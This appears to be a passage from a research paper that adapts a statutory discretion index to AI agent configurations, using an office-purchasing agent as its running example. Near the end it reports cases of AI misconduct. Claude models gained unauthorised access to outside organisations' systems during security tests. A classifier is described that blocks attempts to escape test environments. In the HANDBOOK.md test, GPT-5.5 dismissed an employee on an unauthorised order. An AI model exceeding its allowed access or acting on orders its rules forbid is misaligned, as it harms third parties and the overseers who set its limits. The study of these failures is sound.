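The theories behind the indices also depend at least partly on how agencies behave. In Epstein and O'Halloran's theory, legislators use constraints to guard against bureaucratic drift. If constraints generally had no effect on agencies, legislators would need another reason to write so many. They might want to impress voters or satisfy an interest group, as Congress sometimes does. The index would then measure legislators' wish to be seen exercising control, and its correlation with divided government would mean something quite different.

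## Scoring an AI agent with the index

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy its office supplies. The agent reads requests from staff, compares suppliers and places orders. A coder divides the agent's configuration into 20 provisions.

Eight of the provisions delegate. Five are instructions that let the agent choose suppliers, decide how much to order, decide when to reorder, settle disputes over damaged goods, and pick a "reasonable substitute" when a product is out of stock. The other three give it tools: a price-comparison program, an email account, and the company's ordering system. Another six fix details, such as the delivery address. The last six each impose a different kind of constraint.

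| Provision in the configuration | Nearest kind on the American list |
|---|---|
| Get three quotes before using a new supplier | Rulemaking requirements |
| Send the finance team a weekly report | Reporting requirements |
| Stop ordering on 31 December unless someone renews the authority | Time limits |
| Spend no more than $5,000 a month | Spending limits |
| Don't buy electronics | Exemptions |
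| Ask the person who made the request before substituting a product | Consultation requirements |

The coder's checklist has twelve kinds of constraint: Epstein and O'Halloran's list without public hearings and compensations, which have no obvious counterpart in office purchasing. The delegation ratio is 8/20, or 0.40, and the constraint ratio is 6/12, or 0.50, so the discretion index is 0.40 × (1 − 0.50), or 0.20.

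### Where the match with a statute is forced

Congressional Quarterly's editors had already divided the American laws into provisions, but nobody does this for an AI agent's configuration. The coder has to treat a sentence, a tool and a software setting as the same kind of unit, though they have little in common.

Delegation is harder to match. An agency normally has no power that a statute doesn't give it, but the effect of leaving a setting out of an agent's configuration depends on the software's defaults. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, inspected applications built with AutoGen, a software framework for AI agents, and treated each as able to run any code unless its developer had switched that ability off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes the opposite default in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, where users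 must approve each action unless they change the settings. Scoring only what the developer wrote would miss a delegation in the first case and a constraint in the second.

Tools also mix authority with capacity. The purchasing agent has an email account for negotiating with suppliers, but it could use the account to write to anyone. A government agency gets its authority from the statute, and its staff and equipment from a separate budget.

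The match for constraints is closer, but the checklist gives the same mark whether the $5,000 limit is a sentence in the instructions or a check in the ordering system that rejects larger orders. Limits on appointments are an awkward fit too. The nearest equivalent is a limit on which other AI agents the first one can start, and an AutoGen feature can let a system create agents without end. A new agent's configuration might leave out the spending limit, whereas officials whom an agency appoints must still obey the agency's statute.

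### Testing the score

A useful score should change a lot when the agent's freedom changes a lot, and stay the same when only the wording changes. The table shows how each of four separate edits to the original configuration affects the purchasing agent's score.

| Edit | Delegation ratio | Constraint ratio | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8/20 | 6/12 | 0.200 |
| A person must approve every order | 8/20 | 7/12 | 0.167 |
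| An unrestricted command line replaces the price-comparison program | 8/20 | 6/12 | 0.200 |
| The delivery instruction becomes five instructions | 8/24 | 6/12 | 0.167 |
| One delegating instruction becomes five | 12/24 | 6/12 | 0.250 |

The approval rule stops the agent from completing an order alone, yet it lowers the score by only a sixth. This is the problem of the decisive constraint again. The small drop might be about right if the approver clicks "yes" without reading, but the score would be the same if the approver rejected half the orders. The table assumes that the company adds the rule to the existing provision on the ordering system. If the rule were a separate provision, the score would fall to 0.159.

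A command line lets its user run any program on a computer by typing instructions. With an unrestricted one, the purchasing agent could delete files, write new software or order directly from a supplier's website, where the limit in the company's ordering system might not apply. Replacing the price-comparison program with the command line leaves the score at 0.20 because both provisions delegate. If the company kept the price-comparison program and added the command line as a twenty-first provision, the score would rise only to 0.214.

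The index has the same trouble with broad powers in statutes, but a legislature rarely gives an agency the power to do almost anything. Developers often give AI agents powers nearly that broad. Cihon and colleagues rated ten applications, and eight were at the top level for actions, where the agent can run arbitrary code.

The last two edits change only the layout. In the first, the company puts the address, floor, opening hours, contact name and loading instructions on separate lines. The agent has the same choices as before, but the score falls to 0.167, as it did when a person had to approve every order. In the second, the company splits one instruction about choosing suppliers into five, covering paper, ink, furniture, coffee and cleaning products, and the score rises to 0.25.

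The instruction files that software developers write for coding agents vary widely in length and structure. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 2,303 of these files. One had 21 lines in three sections, while another had 329 lines in 74 sections. The files typically had six or seven second-level headings. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract individual instructions from 621 versions of such files and found an average of 24 in each. A coder who counted headings would therefore get a very different denominator from one who counted instructions.

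Grouping instructions by topic doesn't solve the problem. Voria and colleagues considered it, but found that instructions on one topic often required different things. Under "naming conventions", for instance, a file might require one style for functions, another for types and a third for file names. A coder could instead count each decision once, however many lines it takes up. This would undo the split in the delivery instruction, but coders would have to agree on what counts as one decision. Choosing suppliers for paper and coffee could reasonably be one decision or two.

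### What autonomy scales measure instead

Several scales already rate the autonomy of AI agents, and ratings on some of them would reflect the edits that the index handles badly. Cihon and colleagues rate five attributes at three levels each: the actions a system can take, the environment it runs in, how its parts interact, whether it consults a person, and whether people can see what it is doing. The approval rule would lower the purchasing agent's autonomy rating on consulting a person, and the command line would raise its rating on actions.

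But the scale measures what a system can reach and how closely people supervise it. None of its five attributes concerns how much the instructions leave the agent to decide. The company could name one supplier, one brand and one price for every product, and the agent's ratings could stay the same.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who can only watch or switch the agent off. It deliberately separates autonomy from the agent's tools, so an agent with only a calculator can be highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision. The approval rule would make the purchasing agent's user an approver, the fourth level, but access to the command line needn't change the agent's level.

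Anthropic had its language model, Claude, rate the autonomy of individual actions from 1 to 10. Sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6, though it involves few decisions. The score seems to be high because nobody was directing the agent at the time. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate AI agents, similarly describes autonomy as a capacity to operate without external guidance. Like a thermostat, an agent can have a lot of autonomy in this sense and very little discretion.

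### Finding the whole configuration

Anyone coding a configuration first has to find all of it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into three parts: a language model, a harness that turns the model's outputs into actions, and a scaffold that gives it access to tools. Approval checkpoints can be in the harness, while the tools are in the scaffold. Someone who read only the purchasing agent's written instructions could therefore miss a rule that a person must approve orders and a grant of command-line access.

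Configurations also lack a standard drafting form. Voria and colleagues cite one study that found no established structure across 466 projects, and another that identified eight mechanisms for configuring a coding agent, ranging from plain text files to other agents it can run. In their own data, about 31 percent of the candidate instructions weren't stated explicitly. If a file shows an example of a well-written order without telling the agent to copy it, the coder has to decide whether the example counts as a provision.

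Most of this evidence comes from files that developers chose to publish. A company's purchasing agent is more likely to have a private configuration, and even the firm that supplies the language model may not see all of it. Anthropic reports that it has limited visibility into the systems customers build with its models. An agent that seems to act alone in Anthropic's data may have a person checking its work later. An outside coder would have the same problem, since a constraint missing from the available documents may still exist.

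Configurations also change much faster than laws. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers had modified between 59 and 67 percent of the configuration files in more than one commit (a saved set of changes), depending on the coding tool. The median gap between commits was about a day for two of the tools and about three days for the third. In a sample of 100 later commits, 92 added, altered or deleted instructions, and the rest only made changes such as tidying up the files. A score therefore needs a date and a version number. Feng and colleagues put a similar limit on their proposed autonomy certificates, which would lapse if the developer changed the agent's tools, prompts or environment.

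### How well people agree

Three researchers rated the ten AutoGen applications in Cihon and colleagues' pilot. Their agreement across all five attributes was 0.64 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. It was highest for how the system's parts interact (0.67) and for consulting a person (0.65), and lowest for actions (0.30). The low figure is discouraging for a discretion index because actions, meaning what an agent can do, are the attribute closest to delegation. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so the relevant code may not be where a rater expects it.

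The gap between kappas of 0.65 and 0.30 probably exaggerates the difference in agreement, though. As with rare constraints, lopsided ratings lower kappa, and eight of the ten applications received a final rating at the top level for actions. If the individual ratings were distributed like the final ones, two raters would have agreed about 78 percent of the time on actions and 84 percent on consulting a person. All of these figures are rough because there were only ten applications.

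Larger samples exist for the simpler task of sorting instructions by topic. In a study by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, two people independently sorted the contents of 332 instruction files into sixteen topics and agreed on 80.3 percent of the labels they assigned. Agreement was lower on how files had changed. Two people classified 100 commits as adding, fixing or deleting instructions, or as maintenance only, and disagreed about 34 of them.

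It seems easier to decide whether a passage is about testing or security than whether it leaves the agent a choice. None of these studies asked people to mark delegations and constraints, so agreement on a discretion index for configurations could well be lower than 80 percent.

### Language models as coders

Language models can find instructions well but judge them less consistently. Voria and colleagues ran two small models on the same files, and the models agreed on 74.8 percent of annotations. One model kept accepting vague statements as instructions, so the researchers used the other. When a person checked a sample of that model's work, 96 percent of the instructions it extracted were genuine, and it had missed only one. It was 85 percent accurate at deciding whether someone could check compliance from the files an agent produced. More than 90 percent of the corrections to this label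 and to the related decision to include an instruction changed a yes to a no.

The near-perfect recall may be slightly overstated. The checker had helped write the coding guide and was reviewing a list the model had already made, so they could overlook omissions more easily than someone coding from scratch.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues tested a larger model, GPT-5, against their human topic labels. Its F1 score was 0.79 overall and 0.94 for testing, but only 0.48 for a category that includes instructions about the agent's own role and behaviour. Two thirds of the files it put in that category didn't belong there. This is worrying because a discretion index would depend heavily on such passages.

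A model can rate tasks consistently and still give a doubtful answer. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two versions of Claude rate 18,796 tasks from American occupations by how far a person could hand them over to an AI agent. When each model rated 100 of the tasks again, the weighted kappa between its first and second ratings was 0.97 for one model and 0.88 for the other. Agreement between the two models was lower, at 0.77. People could at least partly hand over 35.3 percent of the world's working time by one model's ratings and 51.4 percent by the other's.

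The ratings also depended on how the researchers presented the tasks. In a pilot, ratings of 25 tasks at once agreed only moderately with ratings of the same tasks one at a time (0.60 and 0.56 for the two models). Telling the model that it was a coding agent with tools raised the average rating from 1.33 to 1.64 on a scale from 0 to 3. Configurations could have a similar effect, because they often begin by telling the reader that it is an agent with a certain job, and a model might take on that role instead of coding the text as an outside reader.

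### When the coder resembles the agent

People who code statutes don't particularly resemble the agencies they study, but a language model may code the configuration of an agent built on the same model. Suppose the company tells its agent to order "standard printer paper". A person would notice that this leaves the size, weight and brand open. A model that always fills in those details the same way might miss this and mark the instruction as a fixed detail. The agent would fill them in the same way too, so its orders would look as if the company had specified the size, weight and brand.

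As with statutes, a second model is a weaker check than a second person. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of models judged the same fixed claims, and their errors had a correlation of 0.25. If two coders each misjudged 20 percent of provisions, they would both misjudge the same provision 4 percent of the time if their errors were independent, and 8 percent of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.25. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the correlation is higher for models from the same developer and for models that are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models improved. Using more accurate models as coders may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but increase the proportion that the coders share.

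The same pattern appears when models score work against written criteria, which is much like filling in the constraint checklist. The automated judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) agreed with each other more than with human labels.

Models may also favour their own work, which would matter if a model had written the configuration or was rating its own actions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged answers to medical questions ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding who wrote each answer removed only about 8 percent of the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges using a rubric show a similar preference for models from their own family.

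*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives one reason to treat this evidence with some caution. A model that gets a hard question wrong may also fail to recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote the answer. Researchers should therefore compare how often a judge favours its own bad answers with how often it favours equally bad ones from another model. Ranking answers is also a different task from marking clauses, so a preference in one may not carry over to the other.

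In Anthropic's study, Claude rated almost a million actions by agents that also ran on Claude. Manual checks showed that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but that it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. This made the agents look more closely supervised than they were. The checks don't show whether Claude made this mistake because the agents ran on Claude, since a different model might have made it too.

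### Coding the same text many times

A language model can code a configuration fifty times for little money, which would be impractical for a team of lawyers. A researcher could then publish the spread of scores as well as the average. If the model found between seven and ten delegating provisions in the purchasing agent's configuration, for example, the index would range from 0.175 to 0.25.

Because the coding is easy to repeat, researchers can also run new tests. They could shuffle the provisions, replace words with synonyms or split the delivery instruction into five, then measure how much the score changes when the agent's freedom hasn't. The company could recode the configuration after every edit, which would largely keep scores from going out of date.

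Repetition still can't replace a comparison with human coders, and *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) offers a sensible rule for making one. The researchers had 17,930 conversational turns to label, too many to do by hand. Before looking at any scores, they decided to use a model for a label only if its agreement with the human answers came within 0.05 of the agreement between two people. A mid-priced model passed for ten of the twelve labels. It failed on two rare ones, which required judging whether an idea came from the person or the AI agent, so the researchers gave those to a more capable model that passed. A similar test for configurations would need enough examples of the rare constraints, such as approval by a second department.

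## How instructions to an AI agent combine and what their length shows

Adding a new kind of constraint to the purchasing agent's configuration lowers its score by one twelfth of the delegation ratio, whatever other rules the configuration contains. This assumes the agent follows the new rule and keeps following the old ones. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that language models often don't, because the share of instructions they follow tends to fall as the number of instructions rises.

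### How many instructions models can follow

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 language models to write a business report containing every word on a list. Each word counted as one instruction, and the lists ranged from 10 to 500 words. A program checked the reports and accepted only exact matches, so "accountable" didn't count as "accountability". The best model included 68 percent of the words on the longest lists.

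The decline differed between models. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which work through a problem before answering, included almost every word until the list reached about 150 words. GPT-4.1 got steadily worse as the list grew. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped most of the words early on and then levelled off at a low rate. On lists of 150 to 200 words, models were more likely to miss words near the end of the list.

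Newer models do far better on this test. When Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated it in May 2026, current models included all 500 words. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of the words on most lists of up to 5,000 words. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words at that length, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750. On very long lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output limit on reasoning and wrote hardly any of the report.

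Including a word is an unusually easy instruction, though, because the model has to do it only once and can do it anywhere. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models a harder mixture. Each prompt combined between 1 and 12 rules, drawn from 36 types such as an exact number of paragraphs, a banned letter, or sentences that get steadily longer. On average, the share of rules that models followed fit this formula, where k is the number of rules:

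share followed = 0.72 × 0.922^(k − 1)

When given eight rules, models followed any one rule about 41 percent of the time but all eight only 5.7 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, but its chance of following every rule fell below half once there were seven, even though it could fit thousands of required words into a report. Vasileva's results help explain this difference. When she added more rules, compliance fell most for rules that a model has to track throughout its answer, such as a word count, and much less for a rule to include a certain word.

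*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) found the effect in Claude Sonnet 5 too. Of the model's essays, 94 percent followed all of 10 rules, 24 percent followed all of 40, and none followed all of 80. For the purpose of measuring discretion, these figures overstate the decline, because an essay that breaks one rule counts the same as an essay that breaks them all. If a model followed each of 80 rules 95 percent of the time, and its failures were independent, fewer than 2 percent of its essays would follow all 80. On the same assumption, Sonnet 5's result with 40 rules implies that it followed about 39 of them in a typical essay.

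So models from the first half of 2026 still show the effect, but mainly when the rules are hard to keep track of or when there are very many easy ones. None of these experiments covers the flagship models released in the autumn.

### When another rule weakens the rest

Falling compliance can make a new rule counterproductive. If an agent follows a share p(n) of its rules when it has n of them, it follows n × p(n) rules on average. Adding one more lowers that number if

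p(n + 1) / p(n) < n / (n + 1)

For the twentieth rule, the right-hand side is 19/20. The agent therefore follows fewer rules in total if adding the twentieth cuts its compliance rate by more than 5 percent.

Suppose the purchasing agent always complies when it has only one rule, and each added rule cuts its rate of compliance with every rule to 95 percent of the previous rate.

| Rules in the configuration | Share followed | Rules followed on average |
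|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 81% | 4.07 |
| 10 | 63% | 6.30 |
| 19 | 40% | 7.55 |
| 20 | 38% | 7.55 |
| 30 | 23% | 6.78 |
| 40 | 14% | 5.41 |

Adding a twentieth rule does not change the average number of rules the agent follows. The agent follows the new rule 38 percent of the time but becomes about 2 percentage points less likely to follow each of the other nineteen, which cancels the gain. Every rule after the twentieth lowers the total, so an agent with 40 rules follows fewer rules than an agent with 10. A coder who counted constraints would conclude that the agent with 40 had much less freedom.

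That conclusion would still be right about formal discretion, since the text forbids everything it forbade before, but wrong about how much the rules restrict the agent in practice.

Vasileva's formula predicts that the average model follows the most rules, about 3.5, when it is given 12. She tested no more than 12, so her data don't show the total falling for the average model. The peak varies widely by model. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 97.7 percent of its compliance each time a rule was added, which would put its peak at about 43 rules, far beyond the tested range. DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 72.1 percent, which implies a peak at three.

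Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested up to 20 rules at once on requests for advice. The rules covered matters such as length, format and required sections. Multiplying their compliance rates by the number of rules gives these averages:

| Model | Followed out of 5 | Followed out of 16 | Followed out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 12.1 |
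| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.1 | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.0 |

When Anand and Chattaraj added fifteen rules, GPT-5-mini followed slightly fewer rules than before, while Sonnet 4.6 followed three times as many. Some failures were unavoidable because the rules were drawn at random and some contradicted each other.

These totals also treat every rule as equally easy to follow and equally important. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o always obeyed a ban on commas when that was its only rule, but it met a requirement on how often a specific character appeared only 62 percent of the time. A purchasing agent that failed to put its weekly report in bullet points would gain hardly any freedom, but it would gain a good deal if it failed to ask before substituting a product.

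An added instruction may also have no effect from the start. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* compares two studies of an AI agent that helped people reflect on their work. The prompt in one study included an instruction that was missing from the other, but the agent behaved the same way in both. Rules about countable things, such as the length of its replies, did change its behaviour.

Limits enforced by software don't weaken in this way, because they don't depend on the model's compliance. If the ordering system rejects any spending above $5,000 a month, the agent can't exceed that limit, however many other instructions it has.

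The number of rules that apply to the same piece of work may also matter. *LIFT* (2026) tested models on documents whose sections each had their own rules. When the number of rules per section stayed the same, adding rules elsewhere in the document had only a mild effect on leading models such as GPT-5.5, but GPT-5 nano kept getting worse. A strong model might therefore handle ten rules about furniture and ten about paper well if each order involved only furniture or only paper. This is another reason to separate constraints that cover a whole configuration from those that cover one power.

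The number of rules a model can follow also depends on how often they apply. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95 percent of the replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Kutomanov hopes to use such capacities to measure the load that any prompt places on a model.

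Most of these experiments check only the finished text. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that this text can't show whether the model obeyed an instruction such as "read each file individually". The same is true of the purchasing agent's duty to get three quotes. Researchers would need records of the agent's actions to measure how quickly compliance with such duties falls.

### Conflicting and ranked instructions

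Anand and Chattaraj also tested every pair of their 22 rules. Fifteen of the 231 pairs were impossible to satisfy, such as a limit of 50 words and a minimum of 150. Nine of the fifteen included a rule requiring output in JSON, a strict data format. About 12 percent of the remaining pairs failed more often than expected from the results for each rule alone. For example, Sonnet 4.6 always wrote exactly five bullet points or included a section on assumptions when given one of those rules, but never followed both when given them together. Other pairs succeeded more often than expected.

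Vasileva, by contrast, found that failures were nearly independent. Her prompts excluded combinations known to be impossible, and the few strong links she found were between rules about the same feature, such as two that depended on the number of sentences. The results are compatible if rules interfere mainly when they concern the same part of the output. For the purchasing agent, a rule about choosing suppliers would then be more likely to interfere with another rule about suppliers than with one about the weekly report.

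When two rules conflict and the prompt doesn't say which matters more, the model effectively decides. Vasileva included 444 prompts that were impossible to satisfy. When a prompt banned a letter but required a word containing it, models included the word 73 percent of the time and never obeyed the ban. All 15 models favoured the same rule. A coder would count both rules as constraints and couldn't tell from the text that one of them had no effect.

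Developers try to settle conflicts in advance by ranking instructions. The *Model Spec*, OpenAI's published rules for its models, has five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* ranks duties. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, so a model must fail at the task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training.

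When instructions are ranked, a lower-ranked one may be overridden instead of adding a constraint. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines an instruction as active if no conflicting, higher-ranked instruction overrides it. Suppose a company configures its purchasing agent to use the cheapest supplier, and an employee asks the agent to buy chairs from a particular shop. The company's instruction ranks higher, so it is active either way, but the employee's is active only if that shop is the cheapest. The number of active constraints can therefore change from one request to the next, even though the configuration stays the same.

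A count of active instructions is useful only if models follow the ranking that determines which instruction prevails. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates whether a model follows this ranking from whether it can follow a given instruction at all. *The Compliance Gap* cites an early test by Geng and colleagues in which GPT-4o obeyed the higher-ranked instruction 47 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 20 percent.

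Newer models do well when instructions have only two ranks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 succeeded more than 99 percent of the time on such tests, which include attempts to make a model reveal its confidential instructions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, made the task harder by using up to 12 ranks. They used 427 coding tasks and 426 tasks based on the instructions of real AI agents. Each coding prompt contained 12 style instructions, but higher-ranked instructions overrode about half of them, so counting all 12 would give about twice the number of active instructions.

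The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.5 percent. To pass, a model had to follow every active instruction, so some failures had nothing to do with ranking. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of ranking by varying the number of ranks in the coding tasks from 6 to 12 while keeping the number of winning instructions fixed. Success rates still fell as the number of ranks rose, by 7 to 24 percentage points depending on the model. Some of the fall might come from the longer prompts, which contained more losing instructions for the model to read and reject.

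The way a prompt expresses the ranks also matters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced ranks such as 1, 2 and 3 with scores where the highest number wins, GPT-5.4's success rate on the coding tasks fell by 8.4 points, even though the instructions' order of priority stayed the same. They assigned the ranks at random, so their tests may be harder than real configurations, where a model can often infer that a company's rule outranks a customer's request. But the tests show that even with a clearly written ranking, a coder can't reliably predict which instructions an agent will follow.

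### What a long prompt shows

Differences in topic, drafting style and grants of authority distort the length of prompts as well as laws.

The instructions for real AI agents in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, or roughly 145 words per constraint. A constraint rarely needs that many words, so much of the text is probably background, examples and descriptions of tools. Some of it may increase the agent's freedom. If the company gave its purchasing agent a command line and 800 words on how to use it, the configuration would be longer, but the agent would have more freedom.

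Formatting can lengthen a prompt without adding rules, just as wordy drafting can lengthen a statute. Eliav wrote the same facts in four formats and measured their length in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads. Headings and bullet points took 26 percent more tokens than plain text, and tables took 37 percent more. A company that switched its supplier list from plain text to a table would therefore make its prompt considerably longer.

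Companies also put rules in different places. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test for coding agents, notes that a rule on naming branches (separate versions of a project) could be in either a project file or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Anyone who measured only the project file would underestimate how strictly a company limits its agent if the company kept its rules in the system prompt. Word counts are misleading in a similar way for Sweden, which has many small laws.

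Length would be a better measure if researchers compared configurations for the same job, as Huber and Shipan require statutes to be on the same topic. But two companies' purchasing agents can have the same job and very different tools. Researchers could also remove tool descriptions, examples and background before counting, much as Huber, Shipan and Pfahler cut the parts of their laws that weren't about Medicaid. Once only the limits remained, though, coding them would be simpler than counting their words.

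A long prompt might also constrain an agent less by making it miss some of its rules. *AGENTIF* reports that models rarely follow very long instructions perfectly, but long instructions also tend to contain more constraints, which would itself make a perfect result less likely. Separating the effect of length from the effect of the number of constraints requires an experiment that changes the length and keeps the rules the same.

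In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran an experiment with 1,650 sessions of Claude Code. McMillan used a configuration file to instruct the agent to begin every function (a self-contained block of code) it wrote with a short comment. Varying the file's length from 25 to 500 lines had no detectable effect on compliance. In some sessions, a second file banned comments inside functions, and this conflict had no detectable effect either. For both length and conflict, the data were 10 to 20 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

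This is good evidence that a longer file needn't weaken a simple rule, at least up to 500 lines. That may not hold for harder rules, and most of the sessions used one model, Sonnet 4.6. The result on conflict is also a problem for counting constraints, because the count would include a ban that doesn't restrict the agent if it writes the forbidden comment just as often.

The length of the work seemed to matter more than the length of the file. The odds that the agent would include the comment fell by about 6 percent on average with each additional function it wrote, though the decline was uneven and appeared in only two of the three longer tasks. Kutomanov cites a similar result for conversations of 50 turns, in which compliance fell by more than 11 percent when there was one constraint and by more than 38 percent when there were several. A configuration can therefore restrict an agent less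 at the end of a job than at the beginning, even though its length stays the same.

When Anand and Chattaraj padded a prompt with extra words but kept the same 20 rules, Sonnet 4.6's compliance fell from 63 to 49 percent, while the other two models' compliance hardly changed. Reordering the rules lowered Sonnet's compliance by nearly as much, so the extra length may not have been the cause. When they had a language model rewrite the rules more clearly, without adding or removing any, GPT-5-mini's compliance rose from 20 to 32 percent, a larger change than padding had produced in that model.

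### What experiments could settle

The additivity problem is worse when the index is applied to AI agents. An extra instruction can overlap with other constraints, as in a statute, but it can also weaken existing instructions, or a higher-ranked instruction can override it. The problem is no worse than in statutes for limits enforced by software, and it may be small for a strong model with a few simple rules.

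Length also becomes a worse measure of constraint, even for comparing two agents with the same job, because tool descriptions and layout can add many words without adding any limits.

One large advantage of studying AI agents rather than government agencies is that researchers can run randomised experiments on them. Congress can't pass many versions of the Clean Air Act and assign them to agencies at random. The purchasing agent's six constraints can be included or left out in 64 combinations, and the company could run each combination 50 times on simulated requests. Each constraint would be present in 1,600 runs and absent from 1,600, which would be enough to estimate its effect on, for example, the share of orders that go to new suppliers to within about 3.5 percentage points.

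The same runs would show whether two constraints together restrict the agent by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Researchers could then use measured weights and interactions, whereas Epstein and O'Halloran had to assume that constraints had equal weights and that their effects added up. Researchers would still have to decide which behaviours best reveal the agent's freedom, since a rule about substitutions might not affect the choice of supplier.

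Such experiments can be cheap. Arize spent $209 on 2,345 calls to language models, including trial runs. A full session with an agent would cost more than a single call, though, and a company would have to repeat the experiment whenever it changed models, because a rule that one model usually follows may have little effect on another.

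## Whether instructions predict what AI agents do

The purchasing agent's score of 0.20 estimates its formal discretion, the freedom that its configuration grants. Its actual discretion, the freedom it exercises when it places orders, also depends on the model's training, the surrounding software and the people who supervise the agent. Government agencies have a similar gap between text and practice, but an AI agent's behaviour is much easier to study and can change overnight when a company switches to a new model.

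### What shapes behaviour besides the configuration

A configuration's effect depends on how the model was trained to respond to it, so two companies could give the same instructions to agents built on different models and get different behaviour. The model's developer also gives it standing rules, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*, some of which outrank anything a customer writes. The purchasing agent might therefore refuse an order that its configuration allows.

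Other software can stop an agent after the model has chosen an action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The agent's instructions needn't mention a check like this, so someone who coded only the instructions would miss it.

Supervision changes with the user's experience. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving its actions in about 20 percent of sessions. People with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems.

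A coder who recorded each session's settings would see only part of this change, because automatic approval is a setting but users don't record how readily they interrupt. Individual users may also change less than these averages suggest, because people who dislike delegating may stop using the product before their 750th session.

The agent can also limit its own freedom. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product jointly determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice. The longest 0.1 percent of uninterrupted turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, which supports Anthropic's conclusion because it suggests that better models weren't the only cause.

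### Rules and barriers

An agent can break a rule, whereas a barrier prevents the action. The discretion index gives a written limit of $5,000 a month the same mark as an ordering system that rejects orders over that limit, although the purchasing agent can ignore only the written limit. The difference matters less for statutes, because nearly all of their constraints are rules that courts and budget committees enforce afterwards.

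*PolicyGuard* (2026) tested the effect of adding a check outside the agent while keeping the written policy the same. Agents served simulated airline customers under a company rulebook of several pages. A second copy of the model read the conversation, compared each proposed change with the policy, and either let it through or blocked it and named the missing step. With the check, the share of tasks that agents completed correctly in all four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model.

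This kind of check can fail, because the model doing the checking can also misread the policy. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a related aid as probabilistic and advises against using it as the only control on high-stakes actions. It also warns that the aid may introduce restrictions that the policy doesn't support. An agent could then have less freedom than the text grants.

Instructions can also describe a barrier that doesn't exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests whose instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the models to the real internet. A coder who trusted the instructions would have recorded a strict limit on what the agent could reach.

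Coders can avoid this mistake by recording separately whether the text forbids an action and whether the software prevents it. They can check the software by attempting the action in an isolated copy of the system. For the purchasing agent, they would submit a test order for $5,001.

### Tests of policy-following

In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents obey long company policies. Each of the 65 tasks put an agent in a simulated company with files, email and other office software. The agent received a handbook of 20 to 124 pages and a short request, such as to deal with the day's unread emails. The researchers changed the rules in each handbook so that a model couldn't rely on a handbook it had seen before.

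Programs then checked the results against 824 criteria, an average of about 13 per task. Each model attempted every task four times and passed an attempt only if it met every criterion for that task. The best model, Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2 percent of attempts, and most of the other leading models passed fewer than 25 percent.

In one task, the handbook let only two named people authorise a dismissal. A vice president who was not one of them ordered the agent by email to dismiss an employee immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every attempt that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one attempt, it searched for the required authorisation, found none and dismissed the employee anyway.

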